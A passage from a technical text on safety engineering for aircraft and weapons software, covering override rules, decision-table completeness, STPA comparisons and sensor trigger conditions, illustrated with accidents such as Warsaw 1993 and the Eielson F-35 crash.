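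A *derived requirement* is one that developers add during design and that either does not trace directly to a higher requirement or specifies behavior beyond what the higher requirement calls for. For example, a programmer may decide that a button must stay pressed for 50 milliseconds before the software counts the press, because electrical contacts bounce. No customer asked for this rule, which makes the software ignore very quick presses. The programmer may have no way of knowing what a missed press would do to the aircraft, so DO-178C requires developers to report derived requirements to the engineers responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety.

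The probable cause of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows why such reports matter. According to Leveson and Thomas, the landing software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The software engineers started it early to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded and produced false signals. These signals were expected, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the ground.

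This check can miss a helpful substitution if the requirement behind it is vague. Suppose a system requirement says that the aircraft shall "maximize the chance of a successful launch", and a designer adds a rule to switch missiles when the selected one is blocked. The rule seems to trace to the requirement, so the designer doesn't mark it as derived and the safety assessors never receive it. Strictly, it should count as derived, because nobody said the software could overrule the pilot's selection, but someone has to notice that. In the missile case, even a careful designer might have had nothing to report, because the specification already let the software choose the "best" weapon.

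The rule's label can also mislead. Fleming and Leveson, in *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*, describe a Boeing 747 whose software retracted some of the flaps on the front edge of the wing, which help produce lift at low speed, just as the aircraft was lifting off. Thrust reversers redirect engine exhaust to slow the aircraft after landing, and the software was designed to retract these flaps whenever the reversers were in use, so that the exhaust wouldn't hit the flap panels and shorten their life. On this takeoff, two engines sent false signals that their reversers had unlocked.

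The flaps stayed in for about 23 seconds. The pilots got stall warnings but never knew that the flaps had moved. They kept the aircraft flying until the flaps came out again. The retraction rule was meant to reduce wear on panels, but it could take away lift when the aircraft most needed it. South African investigators found that nobody had identified this possibility when the retraction logic was amended.

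Sorting requirements by their effects is safer. Any requirement that can make the output differ from the operator's command would then go to the safety assessors, whether it is described as a safety feature, a performance feature or a way to save on repairs.

### Reused code and supplier boundaries

Tracing becomes harder when different companies write the software. They usually agree on an *interface control document*, which specifies the format, timing and meaning of the data that passes between their systems. Fleming and Leveson explain that this document does not describe the logic that produces the data. In an example they take from Bartley and Lingberg, one system sends another the signal "flaps extended". The signal could mean that the flaps have reached their first position, that they have left the "up" position, or that the pilot's lever has done either.

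The difference between those meanings can matter. The flaps leave the "up" position almost at once but may need 5 to 10 seconds to reach the next one, and if the hydraulics fail, the lever can move while the flaps stay put. If the flap supplier later switches from measuring the flaps to measuring the lever, the signal's name and format and the interface document all stay the same, so the company using the signal may never learn of the change. Bartley and Lingberg conclude that the engineers who use a signal must assess such changes, because those who produce it don't know what depends on it.

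A missile system could have the same problem with a signal called "station ready". One supplier might use it to mean that a missile is present and powered, while another might also require the missile to have a clear view. A team looking for override rules should therefore ask suppliers for the list of signals and the conditions behind each one.

Reused code carries assumptions from the system it was written for. Europe lost its first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 after engineers reused navigation software from Ariane 4. One calculation could handle any horizontal speed the older rocket would reach at that point in its flight, but the new rocket went faster. The number overflowed, and both navigation units shut down, as their specification required for such an error. A missile-swapping rule could do similar damage if it were reused from the software of an aircraft that never carried practice rounds.

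A good service record is therefore weak evidence that reused software has no unwelcome rules. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a Boeing system that moves an aircraft's control surfaces without pilot input during flight tests. Boeing had already used the system for similar tests when a team applied STPA to it. The team found many scenarios nobody had considered, including inputs the system would not handle properly. The results led to software changes and new procedures.

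### Comparisons with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Studies from outside their group support a more modest conclusion.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, or equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. STPA produced 44 percent of the safety requirements the students reported, FMEA 33 percent and fault trees 23 percent. STPA also covered more types of requirement, but took an average of 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

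Those shares add up to 100 percent, so they show how the methods divided a combined total, not how close any method came to finding every danger. Adjusting for time also shrinks STPA's lead over FMEA. Per hour of work, STPA produced about 23 percent of the total, FMEA 21 percent and fault trees 16 percent. The results come from nine group reports by beginners, and a student who was building a software tool for STPA took part in the researchers' pilot study.

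*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. Both methods found 13 of the hazards, STPA alone found 9, and FMEA alone found 8. This contradicts the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. The two methods found almost the same number of software errors, although STPA gave more detailed causes. The hazards that only FMEA found involved software, single components or the system as a whole, and none came from interactions between components. STPA alone found a few interaction hazards, which matters here because the missile case was an accident of that type.

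The most striking results come from people connected with the method. The FAA sponsored Thomas and Van Houdt's review, but Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Their survey of industry projects includes an engine control system that Rolls-Royce had already analyzed by standard methods and flown for two years. Analysts using STPA then found 30 more causes of unsafe behavior, several of which required late design changes. This shows a further search was worthwhile, but another team repeating the FMEA might also have found something new.

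In a project by MIT and the US Air Force, separate expert teams analyzed an unmanned aircraft, one with STPA and the other with *functional hazard analysis*, which examines what happens when each function of the aircraft goes wrong. The researchers grouped the ways controllers can fail to coordinate into nine categories. Functional hazard analysis found only about a quarter of the known dangerous scenarios. It missed every scenario in five categories, which held about 45 percent of the total, and 55 percent of the scenarios in the other four. But the project aimed to extend STPA to coordination problems, so the test favored STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also rates STPA above functional hazard analysis.

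Thomas's own 2020 comparison has a better design. Teams of professionals separately applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a cooling system without knowing what accidents it had later suffered, so hindsight couldn't help them. Only STPA uncovered the design flaws behind those accidents. But a comparison on one system can't show how often STPA would do better, and the developer of a method is not the ideal person to choose the test.

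In the FAA-sponsored review, about 20 FAA specialists and experts from the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and tried it on real aircraft systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They then compared their findings with problems found in service that they had not known about. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws that professional teams had overlooked, but do not say how many.

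Most of the published results are survey answers. All participants who answered said STPA was better at exposing assumptions about human behavior and automation, and most thought it would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. They answered the 737 MAX question after the accidents had been discussed in detail during the project, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would have found beforehand. The review did not include a full certification project, and its findings are not the agencies' official positions. The review is good evidence that experienced regulators found STPA useful, but it does not measure how much safer STPA makes an aircraft.

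### Completeness, skill and effort

A team cannot tell from an STPA result how many dangers it has missed. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to software that learns by trial and error, acknowledges that it cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario, unlike formal verification, the mathematical proof that software has certain properties. Leveson and Thomas's claim that their four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete" is plausible, since a command must be absent, present, badly timed or of the wrong duration, but it covers only the types. An analyst can still miss situations in which a release signal would be dangerous. A defender of STPA can reply that fault trees and FMEA have the same gap, and that a proof covers only the properties someone thought to write down.

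The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas admitted in 2013 that people had been applying STPA without a rigorous procedure, so he developed the method of listing combinations. Thomas and Van Houdt still say that a team typically needs an expert facilitator, who usually needs years of experience. This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a success may be due more to the facilitator than to the method, and supporters can blame a failure on poor facilitation. But Thomas and Van Houdt also report that people with standard training consistently found the flaws in the engine control system.

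Another objection to STPA is that it takes too much effort, but the evidence conflicts. The Stuttgart students needed more time with STPA, while the defense company L3Harris reported finding relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that a team under pressure concentrate on one loss. A weapons team, for example, could draw the full control structure but look only for commands that might kill friendly people. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes handing repetitive parts of the work to a language model.

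*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which describes a method based on STPA, recommends having several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. This reduces the dependence on any one person, and it also gives a rough idea of what everyone missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same formula works for hazards:

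estimated total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) ÷ number on both lists

In the car study, STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 13 on both lists. The formula estimates the total at 22 × 21 ÷ 13, or about 36. The two lists together had 30, so both methods may have missed about six. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. A rule hidden in a supplier's computer is hard for everyone to find, so the true total is probably higher.

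## Writing an override rule down in full

Once a team has found an override rule or decided to add one, someone has to write it down precisely enough that a programmer, a pilot and a tester would all expect the same result. Rules for choosing a weapon station are a good place to start because they are common and mostly harmless.

### Ordinary station selection

*MIL-A-81359(AS)*, a US military specification for equipment that releases an aircraft's stores, contains such a rule. The pilot selects some stations and a quantity. The equipment sends firing pulses to the highest-priority selected station, moves to the next when that one is empty, and continues until it has released the chosen number. Integrated Publishing's *Priority of Release*, a copy of another page of the specification, puts the outermost stations, 1 and 8, first, followed by 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5, and finally the center.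 When the pilot drops stores one at a time, the two stations of a pair take turns, presumably to keep the wings balanced.

To get its turn, a station needs only to be selected by the pilot and to contain stores of any kind. This is safe as long as the pilot selects only stations that hold the right kind, because the equipment never uses a station the pilot has not selected.

The computer has more to decide on the P-3C and S-3A, two Navy submarine-hunting aircraft. The crew selects a weapon, and the computer checks whether it is available and picks the station. The computer also keeps the onboard inventory, so an error there could make it pick a station with the wrong weapon.

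Even the simpler equipment relies on assumptions that its users may not know. A rack that holds two to six stores sends a signal while it is still loaded. If the signal is still on after six pulses, the equipment moves to the next station anyway, presumably because six pulses should have emptied the rack and the signal must be wrong. But the signal would also stay on if the rack had jammed. The pilot could not tell which had happened from the cockpit counter, because somebody sets it by hand before the flight and it drops by one with each pulse, whether or not a bomb has left.

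### From a sentence to a table

The rule in the missile case went further, because it could fire a missile the pilot had not selected. As a requirement, in wording close to that of *UMich Aero Lecture*, a set of slides that includes the case, it might read:

*If the selected missile is not in a good position and the other missile is, the stores management system shall fire the other missile.*

The sentence does not define "a good position". *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents VERIMED, a tool for catching such vagueness. It translates plain-language requirements into logic five separate times, then checks whether the five versions are equivalent. If they differ, the wording probably allows more than one reading. In one version of the missile rule, "a good position" might mean that the seeker has locked on to the target, and in another that nothing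 on the aircraft is in the missile's way.

Suppose the team decides that it means a lock and writes two rows of a *decision table*, which lists combinations of conditions with the action for each. Then somebody points out that a seeker might see past a thin antenna that the missile itself would hit. The team adds a third row for "line of fire blocked":

| Row | Selected missile has a lock | Selected missile's line of fire blocked | Other missile has a lock | Action |
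|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Any | Any | Fire the selected missile |
| 2 | No | Any | Yes | Fire the other missile |
| 3 | Any | Yes | Any | Fire the other missile |

The new row creates a conflict. If the selected missile has a lock but an antenna is in front of it, row 1 fires it and row 3 fires the other one. No row applies if neither missile has a lock and the selected one has a clear line of fire, so the result depends on how the programmer happened to write the code. Row 3 can also fire a missile that has no lock or is itself behind an antenna.

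### Completeness and consistency

A table is *complete* if at least one row applies to every combination of its conditions. It is *consistent* if two rows with different actions never apply at the same time. If c₁ to cₙ are the conditions of the rows, ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", then:

complete: c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is always true

consistent: cᵢ ∧ cⱼ is never true when rows i and j have different actions

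*The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)* (2019) describes a stricter property. A table is *proper* if its rows never overlap, even when they agree. Rows 2 and 3 overlap when the selected missile has no lock and a blocked line of fire while the other missile has a lock. In both rows, the action is then to fire the other missile, so they don't conflict, but a later change to one of them could create a conflict.

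The team can remove all these faults by defining a missile as *usable* if its seeker has a lock and nothing blocks its line of fire:

| Selected missile usable | Other missile usable | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fire the selected missile |
| Yes | No | Fire the selected missile |
| No | Yes | Fire the other missile |
| No | No | Fire nothing and show why |

The table now depends on four facts, two about each missile, which makes 16 combinations. Each combination falls in exactly one row, so the table is complete, consistent and proper.

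### Adding live and practice missiles

Software following this table would still have launched the live missile. The third row applies because the practice missile was not usable and the live one was. The same row can also cause the opposite harm, when a pilot needs a live missile against an attacker and the software launches a practice one.

Checking the table against itself cannot reveal this fault, because the table does not distinguish one missile from another. *DesCert* (2022), a method for designing software with certification in mind, uses the term "internal" completeness for the absence of gaps that a tool can find. To find the missing distinction, the team has to compare the table with the hazard analysis constraint that no live missile may leave the aircraft without a live-launch command.

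A computer can help with that comparison. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* uses a logic solver to check whether the requirements can all be met while the constraint is violated. If they can, the requirements do not guarantee safety. Here the solver would find the case of an unusable practice missile beside a usable live one. But, as with the lists of combinations in STPA, somebody must first specify that missiles can be live or practice.

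The repaired table allows a swap only between live missiles:

| Selected missile usable | Other missile usable | Both known to be live | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Fire the selected missile |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fire the other missile and tell the pilot |
| No | Yes | No | Fire nothing and show why |
| No | No | Any | Fire nothing and show why |

The word "known" handles the case where the ground crew forgot to enter what it had loaded, because the software now won't make the swap if a missile's kind is unknown. The extra condition doubles the number of combinations to 32, which means more testing.

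### Questions the repair raises

After the repair, there will more often be no acceptable missile left. The software then fires nothing, but the table does not specify what happens to the command. Suppose the pilot keeps holding the trigger while the aircraft turns, and a second later the antenna is out of the way. The first row now applies, and the missile launches. A pilot in combat might want this, but one who has just seen a friendly aircraft cross in front would not.

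The command therefore needs an expiry time, or the software must require a new pull. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, recommends stating how long each command stays valid and which other command would reverse it. No command reverses a missile launch, and having to write that down might make a designer more cautious about automatic launches.

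The table also omits which target each missile has locked on to. If the two seekers are following different aircraft, swapping missiles also swaps targets, so applying the second row could shoot down an aircraft the pilot never aimed at. A better condition would require the other missile to be locked on to the same target. Two live missiles may also differ in range or warhead.

The first row also has a weakness, because it lets the software fire the selected missile without checking its kind. If the display labels a missile of unknown kind as a practice round, the pilot can launch a live one even without a swap. The team could require a known kind in this row too, but then a pilot in combat would be unable to fire if someone had forgotten to enter the missile's kind.

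A team could keep adding conditions indefinitely. Leveson writes that the only complete specification of something would be the thing itself, so she aims for one that is *sufficiently complete*, meaning that it distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable software in the respects that matter to the designers and the customer. For safety, the hazard analysis helps determine what matters. For example, the table has to distinguish between missiles with different targets, but not between missiles with different paint.

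### What table checks found on the A-7

Engineers have used tables to specify whole aircraft software programs. The software engineer David Parnas introduced a general way of writing requirements as tables of relations between variables. A related method, *Software Cost Reduction* (SCR), goes back to a 1979 requirements document for the flight software of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft.

Parnas and Madey later gave SCR a framework with four sets of variables. *Monitored* variables are facts about the world that the system must respond to, such as whether a missile is live. *Input* items are the data the computer receives about those facts, such as a code the ground crew has entered. *Output* items are the signals the computer sends, and *controlled* variables are the facts about the world that those signals change, such as whether the missile leaves its rack.

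Engineers write the required behavior as a relation between monitored and controlled variables, and separately describe how sensors and other devices connect these variables to the computer. The missile requirement would then concern live missiles, and a separate description would cover how the computer determines that a missile is live. With the two separated, a reviewer can see that the code might be wrong even when the rule is right.

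Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, tested how well a computer could check such tables. They used a revised version of the A-7 document that two teams had already reviewed carefully, one of computer scientists and one of engineers who maintained the flight software.

The tool first checked 36 tables, with 98 rows in all, for gaps and conflicts. It found 17 real errors, all of them missing cases, and raised two false alarms. In nine of the errors, a variable called "Slewing" had three possible values but the tables covered only two. In three others, the revised document divided steering into four phases instead of three, and nobody had updated the tables.

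The tool then looked for conflicts in 700 rows that describe how the software changes from one mode to another. It found 57, of which 54 were in the table for weapons modes. Heitmeyer and colleagues think a few of these conflicts could never arise in practice, because some events are impossible under certain conditions. Many of the others came from ambiguities in the prose documents that the table was based on. The whole analysis took 245 seconds of computing time.

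The researchers explain that all the errors in the first set were gaps because gaps are harder to spot than conflicts. A reviewer can see a conflict by comparing two entries in the table, but to notice a gap the reviewer must know every value a variable can take, and that information was elsewhere in the document or missing. The original A-7 document also left the weapons mode undefined when no weapon was allocated, much like a rule that doesn't say what happens when no acceptable missile remains. A later version of the model added a mode called "None".

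Automating these checks gives reviewers more time for questions a computer cannot answer. Specialists reviewing the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada did similar checks by hand, on documents that weighed 40 kilograms. Parnas observed that these simple checks took too much time and distracted the specialists from harder safety questions.

### The TCAS II specification

The best-known use of tables in civil aviation is the specification of TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. The pilot still flies the aircraft, but the system's logic is as intricate as that of many override rules and includes inhibitions, such as one that prevents it from advising a descent when the aircraft is too close to the ground.

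From 1983 the system's official description combined English with about 300 pages of *pseudocode*, an informal programming language. In 1990 a committee from industry and government began to write proper requirements in English. Meanwhile, Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues were writing a formal version as an experiment, described in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (1992). The committee dropped its English version and adopted the formal one.

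One of its rules covers when TCAS II stops treating another aircraft as a threat and moves it directly to the lowest of four classes, "other traffic". *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the condition as a formula. With single letters for the names, it is:

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (A ∧ ¬R) ∨ (A ∧ B ∧ R ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ G

Here ¬ means "not". Leveson and colleagues used an *AND/OR table* instead. The conditions in a column must all hold, a dot means that a condition does not matter, and the rule applies if any one column is satisfied:

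| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the other aircraft has stopped reporting its altitude | T | T | T | · |
| B: its bearing is valid | F | · | T | · |
| R: its range is valid | · | F | T | · |
| P: it meets the test for nearby traffic | · | · | F | · |
| Q: it meets the test for a potential threat | · | · | F | · |
| G: it is on the ground | · | · | · | T |

A pilot who has never seen a logic formula can use the table's first column to question whether an aircraft should drop from the highest class to the lowest because its altitude reports have stopped and its bearing is invalid, though that may be the right choice.

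Aviation experts who knew little or nothing about software found errors in the TCAS II tables, and some engineers said that the tables resembled ones they already used. *The role of formalism in system requirements*, however, rates Parnas's tables as needing mathematical training. The two judgments are compatible because an AND/OR table covers only one condition at a time, while Parnas's tables describe whole relations between variables. Leveson and colleagues' case for their notation rests on their own project, and they admit that nobody had tested experimentally whether it helps people find errors.

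According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, a computer check later found errors in large parts of the TCAS II specification that an extensive manual review had missed. As on the A-7, the check was for missing and conflicting cases.

The old pseudocode caused a different problem because it contained the basic information but not the reasons for it. The researchers could not always tell a real requirement from an accident of programming. They began with a simple model but had to complicate it to match errors and poor decisions in the pseudocode, because manufacturers had certified their equipment against it. The people responsible for TCAS II were trying to reconstruct the original reasons from old memos and colleagues' memories.

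An override rule should therefore have its purpose written beside it. For the missile rule, the purpose might be that the swap saves a pilot in combat the time needed to select again. Someone planning a practice shot on a ferry flight could then see that this reason did not apply.

### Wrong programs and incomplete specifications

If the table requires the software to fire nothing and the program fires the live missile, the program contradicts its specification. A tester who compares the two will find the error, and a programmer can fix it. But if the table never distinguishes live missiles from practice ones, the specification itself omits a fact about the world. According to Alberico and colleagues, this happened in the missile case.

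A specification can also be wrong without omitting anything, for example if it includes the kind of missile but ranks live ones first.

In the 1980s, Leveson and her colleagues drew up 26 criteria for finding missing or ambiguous requirements, and by 2000 they had about 60. One criterion requires the software to have a defined response when an expected input does not arrive for some time. The missile table would fail it because it has no row for a seeker that stops reporting. Leveson says her checks for missing cases do not guarantee that a specification contains every assumption about the environment. Many of those assumptions are specific to one application, such as the difference between live and practice missiles.

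She also describes psychological experiments that give reason not to trust a tidy table. People who received an incomplete description of a problem solved it less well than people who received none, because they assumed the description was complete. In Baruch Fischhoff's experiment with fault trees, even experts failed to consider causes missing from the diagram, though they could be expected to know them. A reviewer with a complete and consistent missile table might therefore be less likely to think of practice missiles than one with no table. It would be sensible to ask pilots and ground crew what could go wrong before showing them the table.

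### Default values

Default values often come from a similar omission. The specification covers each value an operator might enter but not the case where the operator enters nothing, so the software supplies a plausible value.

In *The Importance of Switchology*, Gentner, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, describes how this almost killed someone. Gentner was carrying two live 500-pound bombs with fins that could stay folded for a free fall or open to slow the bomb. The ground crew had wired the fins to open regardless of what the pilot selected in the cockpit. The pilot's setting affected only the computer's calculation of when to release the bombs.

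Gentner prepared two release programs before takeoff. The first would drop one bomb and had the correct high-drag setting. The second, a backup, would drop both, but Gentner forgot to set the drag, so it kept the default of free fall. Delays then left the two aircraft short of time, and the flight leader switched to the backup plan.

On the first run, no release cue appeared before the aircraft reached its minimum altitude, so Gentner broke off. On the second run, the cue appeared and Gentner released the bombs. The computer had calculated for free fall, but bombs with open fins slow quickly and must leave the aircraft closer to the target. The bombs landed about 1.5 miles short, roughly 2,000 feet from an occupied tower. Gentner had also strayed more than 40 degrees from the permitted heading, which may have affected how close the bombs came to the tower but would not by itself make them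 fall short.

Gentner takes the blame for not pressing one button and for not checking the settings during a 30-minute wait. Both points are fair, but a different specification could have caught the mistake. The drag setting could start as "not entered", with no release cue until the pilot chooses a value. A pilot in a hurry would then have to make an extra press. The second program could instead copy its drag setting from the first, which would have been right on this flight but wrong on one that used different bombs for the backup plan. A blank setting is safer when a wrong value could kill someone and the operator has time to fill it in.

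Leveson's specification language applies the same principle to what the computer stores about the outside world. These values start as "unknown" when the computer is switched on and return to "unknown" after an interruption. Sensor readings also expire. In her example of an altitude switch, the software stops using an altitude reading after two seconds without a new one. Leveson writes that many accidents have come from software that assumed nothing had changed while it was off, or that started with wrong values.

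A GPS receiver may have caused a much worse accident in this way on December 5, 2001, near Kandahar, Afghanistan. According to the Los Angeles Times article *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, an Air Force controller on the ground changed the receiver's batteries while calling in an airstrike. After a battery change, the receiver automatically displayed its own position. The controller did not re-enter the target's coordinates and radioed the displayed ones to a B-52 bomber, whose bomb hit American soldiers and their Afghan allies.

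The strike itself is well documented. The Defense Department's press service reported the same day that a B-52 had dropped a 2,000-pound guided bomb about 100 meters from the troops (Rhem, 2001, *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds*). The bomb killed three Americans and injured 19. The Afghan death toll is less certain. The Pentagon first put it at six, while local commanders and villagers put it at about 25.

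The evidence for the battery change is weaker. The Los Angeles Times relied on defense officials who would not give their names, and the military had not finished its investigation when the article appeared in March 2002. No official finding on the cause appears to be public. In January 2003, The Christian Science Monitor's *In era of high-tech warfare, 'friendly fire' risk grows* gave the same battery explanation for a different bombing, near Mazar-e Sharif, so at least one of the two newspapers may have linked it to the wrong event. Time's later *The Curse of Friendly Fire* describes the Kandahar strike but says the unit itself transmitted the position to the bomber, whereas the Los Angeles Times reported that the controller read it out by radio.

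The battery story is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The default it describes would be sensible for a lost soldier, but it is dangerous in a unit that also holds target coordinates, because both positions are strings of numbers that look alike. After a loss of power, the target field could show "no target" until someone enters one. The unit could also warn the user when the target and its own position are the same. It should not refuse such a target, because troops about to be overrun sometimes call in fire on their own position.

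## Choosing the sensor conditions that trigger a rule

The *trigger condition* of an override rule is the set of sensor readings and internal states that make it act. A decision table can include the condition "the missile is live", but the software must infer this from a code that somebody typed in or a voltage from a sensor. If the inference is wrong, the rule can act wrongly even when the table has no gaps or conflicts.

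Any trigger condition can lead to a *wrongful action*, in which the rule acts when it should not, or a *wrongful inaction*, in which it fails to act when it should. A stricter condition usually means fewer wrongful actions and more wrongful inactions. The break-even condition for overrides suggests how likely it should be that action is needed before the software acts. But the harm from each error can change from one landing to the next, while the trigger condition usually stays the same.

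### Has the aircraft landed?

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing after touchdown. They reduce the wing's lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. Thrust reversers also help the aircraft stop, but both can be deadly in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and the crash killed all 223 people on board. Designers therefore program computers to refuse commands for full spoilers or reverse thrust until the aircraft is on the ground.

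No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the software has to infer it from other measurements. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes how the A320 did this. The spoilers deployed if both main landing gear struts, the shock absorbers above the wheels, were carrying at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers needed the load on both struts, whatever the wheel speed.

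On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The pilots had banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched first, 770 meters along a 2,800-meter runway. The computers kept the spoilers and reversers locked until the left strut registered the landing nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 meters beyond it. One of the two pilots and one passenger died.

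The aircraft was moving fast enough for its wings to hold up most of its weight, so the left strut carried less than the required 6,300 kg, even though that was only about a ninth of the aircraft's weight that day. Spoilers would have removed that lift and pressed the left wheels down, but they could not deploy until those wheels were already pressed down.

The second condition, wheel speed, might have broken this circle, but it was not met either, probably because the left wheels had barely touched the runway and a tire that skims over water (*aquaplaning*) does not spin up properly. A light touchdown on a wet runway could keep both conditions from being met at once.

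The report gives conflicting accounts of when the wheel brakes could work. In its history of the flight, the brakes depended on the same 72 knots and started to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. Its technical description says the 72-knot condition did not apply to the brakes, which instead used a condition based on a reference speed that the brake computer calculates. In both accounts, the wheels had to be spinning.

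Between the left gear's touchdown and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.9 meters per second every second. Without the delay, braking at that rate from the first touch would have stopped it about 40 meters before the end. The calculation is too rough, and the margin too small, to prove that the aircraft would have stayed on the runway, but it would have been moving much more slowly if it had run off the end.

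The Main Commission mainly blamed the crew, who could still have broken off the landing but touched down too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind well over the 10-knot limit. It named the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor. The pilots had no way to override the lockout in an emergency, and the commission recommended that Airbus study giving them one.

The Lauda Air and Warsaw accidents show why no load threshold suits every landing. A strict condition can delay the spoilers by a few seconds, which does little harm on a long, dry runway but can kill people on a short, wet one. The trigger condition did not include the length of the runway or the water on it.

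### Combining several sensors

Designers rarely rely on one sensor for a dangerous decision. How they combine several of them determines which error becomes more common. Suppose each sensor wrongly reads "on the ground" one time in 100 when the aircraft is flying, and wrongly reads "in the air" one time in 100 when it has landed. If the errors are independent, the results are:

| Software treats the aircraft as landed when | Wrongful action | Wrongful inaction |
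|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reads "on the ground" | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two sensors do | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Either of two sensors does | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring a signal from both sensors makes sense for thrust reversers, because deploying them in the air is much worse than deploying them late. A signal from either sensor can be enough if the rule does no harm when it acts wrongly. Voting among three sensors makes the rule less likely to act wrongly or fail to act when it should, and many aircraft use some form of voting.

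All these figures depend on the errors being independent. If ice, a maintenance mistake or a design flaw can mislead every sensor at once, the chance that all of them are wrong is approximately

s + eⁿ

where s is the chance of such a shared cause, e is the chance that one sensor is wrong by itself, and n is the number of sensors. With three sensors that each err once in 1,000 uses, eⁿ is one in a billion. If a shared cause misleads them once in 100,000 uses, the true figure is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times worse. A fourth sensor of the same kind would make no noticeable difference.

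### When every valid sensor was wrong

An accident in Alaska shows what the formula leaves out if a designer sets s to zero. On January 28, 2025, the nose landing gear of an Air Force F-35A failed to retract properly after takeoff from Eielson Air Force Base. Water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid and frozen. According to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*, the pilot went through several checklists, held a conference call with engineers and tried to center the nose gear.

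During those attempts, ice also formed inside the main landing gear struts and kept them from extending fully. All the valid *weight-on-wheels* sensors, which detect whether the gear is supporting the plane's weight, then indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The flight control software switched to the rules it uses on the ground, and the aircraft became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected and had minor injuries. The crash destroyed the aircraft, which the Air Force valued at $196.5 million.

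The stick still worked, but the software had changed modes and no longer handled the pilot's commands as it would in flight. Changing modes makes sense after a real landing, when the wheels hold the aircraft steady and the software no longer has to.

The sensors correctly detected that the struts had not extended. The error was inferring from a compressed strut that the aircraft was on the ground. The opposite error had occurred at Warsaw, where an aircraft on the runway was treated as airborne because one strut was not compressed enough. Checking the sensors for faults would not have exposed either error.

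Agreement among the Eielson sensors was therefore weak evidence that the jet had landed. It showed that the struts were in the same condition, but the same contaminated fluid could explain that as easily as a landing could. The jet had been flying before the switch, and an aircraft has to come down to a runway before it can stand on its wheels. That history made a shared fault far more likely than a landing.

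Weapons software can have the same problem. Suppose the mission computer and the stores management system both list the missile on the left wing as a practice round. If one copied the list from the other, or both took it from the same mistyped entry, their agreement is no better evidence than a single listing.

### How the A320 guards against a stall

Another common trigger is meant to detect that the aircraft is about to stall. The A320's rule for this is called angle-of-attack protection, and three very different flights show how its trigger can go wrong or have unwelcome effects. *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), from Spain's investigation agency CIAIAC, describes the rule as it stood in early 2001.

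When the angle of attack passes a first limit, α_prot, the pilot's sidestick commands an angle of attack instead of an acceleration. The aircraft flies at α_prot if the pilot releases the stick and at the hard limit, α_max, if the pilot holds it fully back. α_prot was 12° and α_max was 15° with the flaps fully extended for landing, and they were 14.5° and 17.5° with one step less flap.

The rule also contains a damping term. An aircraft at a high angle of attack tends to swing slowly between losing speed as it climbs and gaining speed as it descends, a motion called a *phugoid*. To damp this motion, the software lowers the nose when the aircraft slows and raises it when the aircraft speeds up.

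A related rule, called alpha floor, automatically sets the engines to full go-around thrust when the angle of attack gets too high. It does not act below 100 feet during a landing.

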